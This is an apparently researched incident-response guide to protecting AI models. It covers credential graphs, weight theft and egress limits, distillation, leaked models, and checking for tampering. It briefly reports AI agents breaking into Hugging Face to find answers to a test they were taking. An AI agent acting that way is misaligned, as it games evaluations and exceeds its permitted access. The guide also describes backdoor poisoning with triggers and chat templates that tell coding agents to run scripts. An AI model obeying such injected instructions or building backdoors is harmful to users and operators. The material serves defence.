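Blocking pods from the metadata service stops an intruder in one pod from taking over the node's cloud role. Hugging Face has since done this on all its clusters, and Delinea considers it the most effective single change against this kind of attack. It would have blocked the agents' route to the storage driver's tokens, but it would not have protected the AWS keys and database password in the worker's environment. It also doesn't stop someone who already controls the node. Jobs that rely on the node's role need their own identities before the block is applied, or they will stop working.

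Separate cloud accounts for training, serving and publishing keep experiments apart from the systems that customers depend on. A training job's role has no permissions in the other two accounts unless someone deliberately grants them. The weak points are the tools that work across all three. Hugging Face had separate clusters, but its connector had administrator rights on many of them. A shared build system, private network or secret store can undo the separation in the same way.

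LiteLLM applied the same idea to its build process after the March attack. It began running unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, and began replacing its long-lived publishing credentials with ones that its build system obtains for each release. These credentials are only as safe as the code repository that controls the build, and in October an attacker with a token for LiteLLM's repositories released another poisoned version.

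Services can also reject credentials used from outside an approved network. The Hugging Face agents used the node's temporary credentials from two outside hosting companies. A rule accepting those credentials only from Hugging Face's own network would have blocked these requests, but it would not have stopped the agents from sending the same requests through the compromised node.

Almost no program needs to hold a signing key, so the company can keep it in a separate service that signs tokens on request. An intruder who takes over a program allowed to request signatures may still obtain them, but cannot steal the key itself, and the service can log everything it signs.

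### A graph with five credentials

Suppose an intruder takes over a training host at the company from the earlier examples. The host holds the first two credentials below, and the other three are stored elsewhere.

| Credential | Where an intruder can find it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Training job's cloud role | Training host | Training data, checkpoint store, secret store |
| Source-code token | Training host | Code repositories and, by changing the code there, the build system |
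| Model-publishing token | Build system | The company's public model page |
| Serving administrator's credential | Secret store, build system | Serving cluster |
| Customer database password | Serving cluster | Customer database |

From the host, the intruder can reach all eight systems in the last column. The serving administrator's credential is the most dangerous of the five because its holder can run programs on the company's GPUs and create new credentials for the cluster.

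Two of the permissions are unnecessary. The training job never uses the secret store, but its role grants access because somebody copied the role from another job that did use it. The host only needs to download code, but its source-code token also lets it change code.

| Permission removed | Systems the intruder can reach |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Reading the secret store | 7 |
| Changing code | 6 |
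| Both | 3 |

Removing access to the secret store protects only the store itself, because the intruder can still get the serving administrator's credential from the build system. Removing the ability to change code protects the build system and the public model page, but the intruder can still get the credential from the secret store. Removing both permissions blocks both routes to the credential and puts five systems out of reach. A responder who tested the changes separately would conclude that the first protects one system and the second protects two, and might decide that neither is worth the trouble.

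These changes help only if the company makes them before the break-in. If both permissions existed while the intruder was on the host, the company has to treat all five credentials as stolen, even if it has since removed the permissions.

The three systems that remain are the training data, the checkpoint store and the code repositories. These are still valuable to the intruder, who can copy the company's models from the checkpoint store. The intruder can also replace the models, because the training job needs write access to save its work there.

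## Judging the theft of model weights and related files

The intruder in the last example could still copy the company's models from the checkpoint store. Revoking a stolen credential doesn't stop anyone from using files already copied, so the responder has to work out which files the intruder took, whether they were complete and what someone else could do with them.

### What each file gives a thief

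The weights are usually worth the most. Someone who has a complete set and the hardware to run it can use the model without paying fees, and the owner cannot see the requests or close the account. They can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, which costs far less than the original training. With the weights, a program can also calculate how each small change to a request affects the answer, and so search automatically for requests that get past the safeguards. Some of those requests may also work on the owner's hosted copy.

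*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, but they don't measure what a buyer would pay for the stolen copy.

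An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts an existing model for one task. A common type stores its changes to a large table of numbers as two thin tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67 million numbers, an adapter of width 16 needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. An adapter is useless without the model it was made for, but if that model is free to download, as in the customer-support example, a thief needs to steal only the adapter to get the whole product.

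Checkpoints often include optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. With the optimizer state, a thief can resume an interrupted training run where it stopped. A thief can run or fine-tune the model without it, so its theft adds little harm unless the run was unfinished.

Losing the training data may hurt a company more than losing the model. The support conversations in the example contain customers' personal details, and if someone steals them, the company may have to notify those customers. RAND notes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers. In that case, the value is mostly in the private portion and in the work of cleaning and labelling.

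An evaluation set contains test questions and often their answers. A model trained on it gets high scores that are a poor measure of its ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for such answers. According to OpenAI, they had inferred that the site might host solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. The owner of a stolen evaluation set may have to write a new one, because the owner can no longer tell which models have been exposed to the old one.

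Stolen prompts, the instructions an application gives its model, show how a product works, but persistent users can often get the model to reveal them. Training code is a more serious loss because it can help a competitor build its next model as well as copy the current one. RAND considers a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, harder to protect than its weights. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many more employees need to know it.

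### What the thief still lacks

RAND lists only two things a thief with the weights still needs: the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power. It put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

That cost assumes the hardware is already in place and busy. A model with 140 GB of weights needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and a 1 TB model needs at least 13, not counting the extra memory each request uses. A state or a large company can use either model, but a thief with one gaming computer can't do much with them.

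The thief also has to split the model across those GPUs, process many requests at once, and match the tokenizer and prompt format the model expects. Free serving software handles most of this for common architectures, but the thief has to write their own for an unusual one. They also don't get the search tools, the filters or the next version, so their copy becomes outdated as the developer improves the model.

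### How long a copy takes

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes used to store each one. At 2 bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. The time to copy them is their size in bits (eight times the size in bytes) divided by the connection speed.

| Connection speed | 140 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 112 seconds | 13 minutes |
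| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3.1 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 9.3 days |

These are minimum times, since they assume the connection carries nothing else. On a fast connection, the copy may be finished before anyone has read the first alert. A 200 MB adapter would take less than three minutes even at the slowest speed in the table. Optimizer state takes longer to copy than the weights, so a thief in a hurry would leave it behind. A common training method keeps two averages per parameter at 4 bytes each, which comes to 560 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model, four times the size of its weights.

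Responders can also start with the amount of data that left the cluster and work out which copies of the model it could have included. Suppose network logs show that 20 GB left while the intruder was inside. That is too little for an ordinary copy of the 140 GB model, or for the 35 GB version that some serving systems store at half a byte per parameter. But a copy compressed to a sixteenth of the original size would be under 9 GB, so responders can't rule out the theft from the logs alone.

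### Egress limits and what defeats them

Model weights are unusually large for secrets, so limiting egress (data leaving a network) can help protect them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. An egress limit therefore works even against a break-in the defender didn't foresee.

A strict limit on outgoing data can block answers to paying users as well as theft, while a loose one lets a thief take more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, since text shrinks much more than weights do. It also sketches a more radical design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for users.

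A speed limit alone only delays theft. At 10 Mbit/s, a thief can copy the 1 TB model in nine days, so the defender also needs a cap on the total data sent or a good chance of noticing the theft within that time. The limit is also weaker if the weights can leave from several places. If they are on four clusters and each may send 10 Mbit/s, a thief with access to all four can take a quarter of the model from each and finish in 2.3 days. Limits on the serving clusters don't prevent theft from a checkpoint store with an unrestricted connection, or by an employee who carries out a disk.

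The other problem is compression, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies in detail. Companies that compress a model for daily use need it to run quickly afterwards. A thief doesn't need that speed, so they can compress the weights much further and repair the damage with more training after the theft.

The researchers model a thief who already controls a server but faces a defender who inspects all outgoing traffic. The thief has to hide pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary answers to fake accounts. The number of days this takes is

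T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. The researchers assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. Putting those numbers into the formula gives these times:

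| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

They also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief on any given day. For text alone, the thief's chance of finishing rises from about 0.2% without compression to 83% with it. These figures are not forecasts, because an attacker who could run 200,000 accounts a day without attracting attention would be exceptional, and the daily chance of detection stays the same in the model however much the thief sends. The table is more useful for showing that serving images and audio from the machines that hold the weights can help a thief as much as compression does.

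How far real models compress is less certain than the abstract's range of 16 to 100 times suggests. The best evidence is for a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the researchers reduced from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, or about 14-fold, just below that range. After repair training, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, compared with 56.5% originally. A 7-billion-parameter model did worse, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at about sevenfold compression, though it got only a twentieth as much repair training. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers report that 160-fold compression left the weights close to their original values, but they didn't test whether the model still worked. A defender setting a limit today could reasonably assume a thief can shrink the weights at least tenfold with some loss of quality, and leave a margin beyond that.

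Brown and colleagues tried three defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, failed because a thief can convert each piece back to a standard form. A watermark, which hides a short code in the weights recording where and when the copy was made, worked better. It takes a tenth of a second to add to a layer and survived some further training, but the researchers didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A responder can use the watermark to identify which copy leaked, though it doesn't prevent theft.

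### Compared with a free model

A model is worth stealing only if it's better than what the thief could download legally. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

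For most criminals, a few months' advantage doesn't justify a difficult theft and a rack of GPUs, especially when they can steal access to the closed model instead. Theft may make more sense for a state that wants to use the best available hacking tool without the model's owner watching, or when the target is a laboratory's unreleased model, which may be further ahead. An ordinary company's fine-tuned model gets its general ability from a free model, so the thief gains what it learned from the company's private data.

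### Distillation copies the ability without the files

A competitor can gain some of a model's ability by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers legitimately distill their own models. Protecting a model's weights doesn't stop a competitor from distilling it covertly, because that requires no break-in.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused seven laboratories in China of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic attributed one campaign, which involved 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators affiliated with Alibaba who wanted transcripts of Claude's reasoning. The laboratories generally went through resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen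 cards or stolen keys. Some also bought records of other people's conversations from those resellers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the three US agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

If each of the 151 million answers had been about 1,000 words long, they would have totaled roughly 900 GB, about the size of a large model's weights. An egress limit wouldn't have stopped this distillation, because the traffic looks like ordinary service to customers. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform well below the original. The copier also has to pay for training and can't inspect the original's internals. A responder investigating suspected distillation should look at account records rather than the file store.

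### Weights that have leaked

In October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image generation, and stole its image models. The files soon spread through public file-sharing networks. The models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, which was already free, so the thief gained the company's improvements to it. Hobbyists mixed the leaked weights into their own models, and after that no takedown could have recovered them.

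The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked without a break-in. Meta gave them to researchers who applied in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, which suggests that a lack of hardware and expertise doesn't hold people back for long when a model is small.

In January 2024 an unknown user posted a 70-billion-parameter model that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. RAND, citing press reports on Mistral and Meta's LLaMA, says that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, has leaked irreversibly. Egress limits in Mistral's or Meta's data centres would not have prevented these leaks, because both companies had handed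 the weights over themselves.

As of 5 December 2026, no outsider was publicly confirmed to have broken into a leading laboratory and taken the complete weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The July intrusion is not a confirmed case either, since Hugging Face reported no theft of weights. A theft may still have gone unreported, because a spy has every reason to keep quiet about it and a victim may not know or may not say.

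### The Fireworks breaches

The nearest recent case is the breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 the company found someone misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the company's account changed. At first, Fireworks said the attacker had read secrets that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, and that it had no evidence of access to models, datasets or the requests passing through its service. On 9 November it said the attacker had also accessed billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete model weights".

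By then there had been a second breach. On 24 October an attacker got into Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter described tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The article links the incomplete models to the first breach.

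Fireworks and three of its customers have confirmed the exposure of the following data:

| Data | Confirmed by | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing records | Fireworks | Includes invoices and payment history, but no card numbers |
| Customers' stored secrets | Fireworks | A limited set of accounts |
| Datasets | Fireworks | A limited set of accounts |
| Incomplete model weights | Fireworks | A limited set of accounts |
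| Driver's licence details | Uber | Nearly 7,900 people in state filings by mid-November |
| Records of coding agents' work | Cursor | One storage bucket, with working credentials in some records |
| AI chat transcripts | Notion | Fewer than 1% of workspaces |

*Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the Uber total, and *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports the Notion share. All three customers trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that the same intrusion caused all three.

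The seriousness of the loss depends on what "incomplete" means. It could mean that the attacker got only some of a finished model's files, or that they got complete checkpoints from training that hadn't ended. Part of a file set may be useless, while a checkpoint saved near the end of training may be almost as good as the final model. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin, uses a word that means "unfinished", which fits checkpoints better but doesn't settle the question. No one has publicly stated that the attacker got a complete model.

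Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its live service, which the Notion transcripts may seem to contradict. Greig (2026) offers a possible explanation in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Notion also used Fireworks to sort conversations into categories, and a job like that may store its input as a dataset. A promise not to keep live requests doesn't cover data that the customer uploads for another purpose. Fireworks attributes the attack to criminals who resell access to language models, so the weights may not have been their target.

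### RAND's security levels

Much of the current discussion about protecting weights uses five security levels that RAND defined in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which types of attacker could carry out each one. A system reaches a level if it can probably withstand the matching type of attacker.

| Level | The attacker it should withstand |
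|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | A top state agency that has made the target a priority |

RAND's most urgent advice to laboratories is to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people read them, and restrict the programs that use them so that attackers can't extract the files through those programs. It also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it. The same advice suits a small company, because a responder has fewer places to check when there are fewer copies of a model.

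Laboratories have since adopted parts of this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed these controls mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability a model might reach, with stricter protection for models that could automate AI research. These documents describe intentions and designs, but don't show how well the protections work in an attack.

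Outside estimates are rough. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker named Ray (unrelated to the software framework) guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on SL4. Ray acknowledged that no laboratory says this publicly.

### Whether anyone can keep out a state

RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that the missing defences might take about five years to develop. A state agency can combine unknown software flaws, bribed employees, tampered equipment and physical break-ins, so blocking one route leaves the others open. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security.

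The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers, partly because the evidence is secret. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations on this scale. A laboratory may therefore benefit a good deal from defences that a determined state could eventually beat, if they make theft slower, more expensive and more likely to be detected. It makes more sense to judge a defence by how likely it is to hold for a given period than by whether it is state-proof.

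RAND's conclusion also applies only to models connected to the internet. A laboratory could train its strongest model on an isolated network, or physically limit the connection to the machines that hold the weights. These measures slow researchers down, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* says laboratories' security teams are trying to improve protection without delaying development. It also reports that the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to turn the highest security level into a standard that companies could adopt.

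Because the lead over free models is short, a laboratory has less to gain from spending years on perfect security. If a rival will be able to download something as good within three months, defences that delay a thief for that long may protect most of a released model's value. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model too dangerous to release, because the harm from a stolen copy doesn't depend on how soon a competitor catches up.

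## Checking whether a model has been replaced or altered

An intruder who can write to a checkpoint store or registry can replace the company's models as well as copy them. Unlike theft, tampering affects everyone who uses the model. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models after the July intrusion, but any company that has lost a write credential has to check its own models.

### From a model's name to its files

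An engineer usually gives a serving system a model name and a version label, such as "production". People can reassign that label to a different version. When the server starts, it looks up the label to get a location, downloads the files there, and assembles the model according to the configuration. Hugging Face keeps past versions of a repository, each under its own hash, but users get the newest version unless they request a particular one.

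A stolen write credential can change the result at any of these points:

| Where the intruder writes | What changes | What a hash of the weights shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Anyone who downloads the newest version gets the new files | A mismatch, if the weights changed |
| Version label | Servers load a different version, which may be a genuine one | A mismatch with the intended version |
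| Storage bucket | The usual address holds different contents | A mismatch |
| Configuration | The model's settings, its hidden instructions or the code it loads | Nothing |
| Loading code | Anything the loading program has permission to do | Nothing |
| Training data | The next model the company trains | Nothing, because no earlier copy of that model exists |

A change to the weights in the registry may not take effect at once. A running server keeps its weights in memory and may not fetch new ones until it restarts, perhaps days later. A node that stores its own copy on disk can keep loading old files after the registry has changed, or altered files after someone has repaired the registry. The responder therefore has to check what each server loaded as well as what the registry contains.

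### Leaked write tokens on Hugging Face

In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched public files on Hugging Face and GitHub for Hugging Face tokens. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that the search found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, in 77 cases to an organisation's repositories.

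The researchers could read and write the repositories for Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three families of language models with millions of downloads. They showed this by creating an empty repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation. They could also change 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

Some of the tokens were an older type, issued to whole organisations, that Hugging Face had already withdrawn. They no longer gave write access, but only Hugging Face's own client software blocked them from being used to read. Lasso edited the client slightly and downloaded a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it, and many of the organisations revoked their exposed tokens the same day.

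Hugging Face removed organisation tokens in 2024, made fine-grained tokens the default and improved its detection of leaked ones, according to its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024). It also scans each upload for secrets and emails the owner if one is valid, as Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains. Anyone who finds a leaked token can now submit it to Hugging Face, which disables it immediately. An automated build system can avoid storing a token by exchanging its own identity for a short-lived token that covers a single repository.

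Ayrey still found 787 working tokens in public datasets, and 70 of them had administrator rights over an organisation. When a Hugging Face token appears in a public repository, the company revokes it automatically only if it belongs to an organisation on its Enterprise plan. Other owners get an email, and many don't act on it. The fall from Lasso's 1,681 tokens to Ayrey's 787 doesn't show that fewer are leaking, because Lasso searched repositories on two sites and Ayrey searched only datasets.

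### Files that run code when loaded

PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, traditionally saves them in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and an attacker can add their own. When a model server loads the file, it runs the attacker's instructions with all of the server's permissions, so the attacker also gains its credentials.

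Hugging Face scans repositories for known malware and suspicious pickle files, and puts a notice on the ones it flags, according to its *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. On a serving cluster, the signs of an attack are a model server that starts a command shell or contacts an unfamiliar address while loading a model. The model may still answer questions well afterwards, so testing its answers won't reveal the attack.

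Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, holds only the weights and a description of their layout. This makes the weight file safe to load, but other files in the repository can still cause code to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November. Its configuration file pointed the loader to the attacker's Python files. If the user had agreed to accept code from the repository, those files ran before the loader read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and the code first compromised the agent's own machine and published its keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign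 of any other victim.

### The bot that converted models to the safe format

To move people away from pickle, Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could name a public repository, and an official bot would propose adding the converted file to it. In February 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, showed that an attacker could take over the service by asking it to convert a malicious model.

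The service had to load a pickle file to convert it, and loading the file ran any code inside. HiddenLayer got its own code to run on the live service and contact an outside address. The bot's token was in the same process environment, so an attacker could have stolen it and sent proposals to any repository in the bot's name. In a test copy of the service, the researchers also showed that a change to the running program persisted after a page refresh. An attacker could have used this to alter every model that people converted afterwards.

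HiddenLayer didn't take the token, but it warned that someone else might already have compromised the service. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organizations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Owners had good reason to trust a security improvement from an official account, and they couldn't check it by reading the weight file, which is a long list of numbers. Eleven months earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors software, had listed the software's PyTorch conversion tool as open to arbitrary code execution.

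A safetensors file can be free of code and still contain the wrong weights. A company that converts its own models should do so on an isolated machine without write credentials, then compare the result with the original.

### Hidden instructions around unchanged weights

Even when the weights are correct, an attacker can change the answers through the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November. Five had malicious templates, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times.

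All five models used GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. Three had templates that inserted a fake instruction when the user's message contained a common phrase. The instruction told coding agents to download and run a script. The other two, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows trojan stored after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software never reads. Their templates made the model begin each answer with a line of code that, if the user ran it, would unpack the trojan.

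The safetensors format prevents half of this attack, since its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end. But models in that format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file. A company that hashes only its weight files would miss a changed template, and so would an evaluation that sends text to the model without the template.

### Weights that behave differently on chosen inputs

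A backdoored model behaves normally until a request contains a trigger, such as a particular name. The attacker can create the backdoor by training a stolen copy of the model further and replacing the original with it, or by adding poisoned examples to the company's training data. The model loads normally, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can look harmless when tested alone and become dangerous once it is mixed with clean data. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of the results, none containing a word of German, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy never answered in German. They then trained another fresh copy on the same 5,000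 results plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The number lists can carry the habit because a model's instructions subtly affect the numbers it picks, and another copy of the same model can learn from the pattern. The researchers also found the dilution effect without this mechanism:

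| Behaviour | Model | Training examples | With trigger, poisoned data alone | With trigger, clean data added | Without trigger, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers | Qwen3-8B | 970 in total, 20% poisoned in the mixture | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
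| Reads other digits as 7 | Small image classifier | 500 poisoned, 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The last column is the closest to an ordinary benchmark, and anyone who tested only for normal behaviour would find its results reassuring. The 4.5% rate of harmful answers is close to the untrained model's rate.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the number lists and the name Michael always appear together, so training can link German to either. It mostly links German to the lists, which don't occur in normal conversation, so the habit stays hidden. The clean data contains lists without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this as

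L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where L is the share of the behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated ones leave it at 3%.

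The formula doesn't cover every result. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data.

Clarke and colleagues cite two earlier studies that gave different results. In Souly and colleagues (2025), about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. In Schrodi and colleagues (2025), replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with clean data almost eliminated the effect. More clean data can strengthen, weaken or hardly affect a poisoning attack, so a company can't rely on dilution for protection.

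The new experiments used small models and data that the researchers had poisoned, and nearly all the language-model runs trained adapters. The German habit also didn't appear when they used a simpler training method. It is uncertain how well the effect carries over to training large models. Still, training a test model on a suspicious batch of data and finding nothing wrong doesn't clear the batch. It is safer for a responder to go back to a version of the dataset from before the break-in.

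Random testing is also a poor way to find a trigger. Suppose a company asks its model 500 questions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the triggering name. If the backdoor works 72% of the time, the company has a 70% chance of seeing no strange answers. One strange answer would change the overall score by at most 0.2 percentage points, so someone would have to read the answers to notice it.

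Testers do better if they can see the suspicious data and build questions from its unusual features. In the experiment on harmful answers, the trigger was an instruction at the start of the conversation. A similar instruction raised the rate of harmful answers to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

### An older or weaker model

An intruder who doesn't know how to train models can still replace one with an older version or a cheaper model. An older version may have a flaw that the company has since fixed, such as a tendency to reveal customers' details. Evaluations or complaints usually reveal a large drop in quality, and the configuration and file sizes reveal a different architecture.

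A recent version of the same model is harder to spot because it has the right size, contains no malware and has a valid signature from the company. If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, its score could vary by about three points either way just from the choice of questions, so a two-point drop between different sets of questions could easily be chance. The company should ask the same questions each time, switch off random sampling and compare the individual answers. An unchanged model on the same hardware and software should repeat nearly all of them, while a different version will change many even if its total score stays the same.

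### The checking procedure

The responder first needs a trustworthy record of what the model should be. This could be a list of hashes from the release, kept where the stolen credentials don't give write access, since anyone who can replace the model files could also replace a list stored beside them. The responder then hashes the files in the store and on each serving node, including the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and loading code, and compares them with the record. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 140 GB model takes less than two and a half minutes.

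If nobody recorded the hashes, the responder can compare the files with an offline backup that predates the break-in. A program that compares the weights layer by layer can show which parts changed. Some differences have legitimate causes, since compressing a model or converting it to another format changes its hash. In that case, the responder can compress or convert the backup in the same way and compare the results.

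Hashes can also help find known malicious files without running them. After Hugging Face disabled the five GGUF models, the German site KIberblick found one of the files still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. According to its *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the site requested only the list of files and their hashes, and one hash matched exactly. But changing a single byte would have prevented the match, so accepting only files with known good hashes is safer than rejecting those with known bad ones.

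Next, the responder reviews the log of writes to the repository, registry, bucket and training data. Each write should match a job or a person who remembers making it. Writes from an unfamiliar address or outside the usual release process deserve attention, and so do proposals that staff accepted from automated accounts. The log should cover changes to labels, which can redirect servers without altering any file. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to rewrite a repository's history, so a copy of the log on another system is better evidence.

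Rerunning the company's evaluations comes last because it is slower and can miss a backdoor. It is most useful for models with no earlier copy, such as one that finished training during the break-in. The tests should go through the real serving system, with its configuration and chat template.

For future releases, the company can have its servers request each model by hash, check a signature before opening any file, accept only file formats that can't contain executable code, and refuse to run code from model repositories. The signature check has to come before loading because a pickle file can run code as it loads.

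### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher's software computes a hash of the model's files and uses a private key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed those exact files. The loader must also check that the key belongs to the expected publisher, or an attacker could sign a replacement with their own key.

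If the key is still secret, a valid signature therefore identifies the publisher and proves that nobody has changed the files since they were signed. It doesn't show that the model is safe. If an intruder poisons the training data, the company will train a backdoored model and sign it in good faith. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists signed commits among the Hub's security features. These identify who made a change to a repository, but they don't show that the change is safe either.

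A thief with the signing credential can make a replacement model that passes every signature check. If the company revokes the credential, servers that check for revocation will stop accepting the thief's files, but they may also reject every genuine model signed with that credential. A trusted timestamp can separate models signed before the theft from later ones, if the company knows when the theft happened. A public log of signatures lets the company look for any it didn't make. Without timestamps or a log, the company has to go back to hashes recorded before the break-in and sign the matching files again with a new key.

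Storing the signing credential separately from the write credential makes it less likely that an intruder can publish a convincing replacement model. If one build job holds both, an intruder can steal them together and use them to sign and upload the replacement.

### One label and two servers

Suppose the company runs its customer-support model on two servers. Server A requests whichever version the registry labels "production", while Server B requests the version with a fixed hash. At 14:10 on Monday, an intruder with a stolen write token uploads altered weights and moves the "production" label to them.

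Nothing changes at first, because both servers still have the original weights in memory. At 02:00 on Tuesday they restart as usual. Server A follows the label and loads the altered weights, and Server B loads the original ones. At 10:30 an engineer notices that the servers report different hashes for the same model name, and takes Server A offline. According to the log, the change was made on Monday afternoon, but Server A served the altered model to customers for only eight and a half hours.

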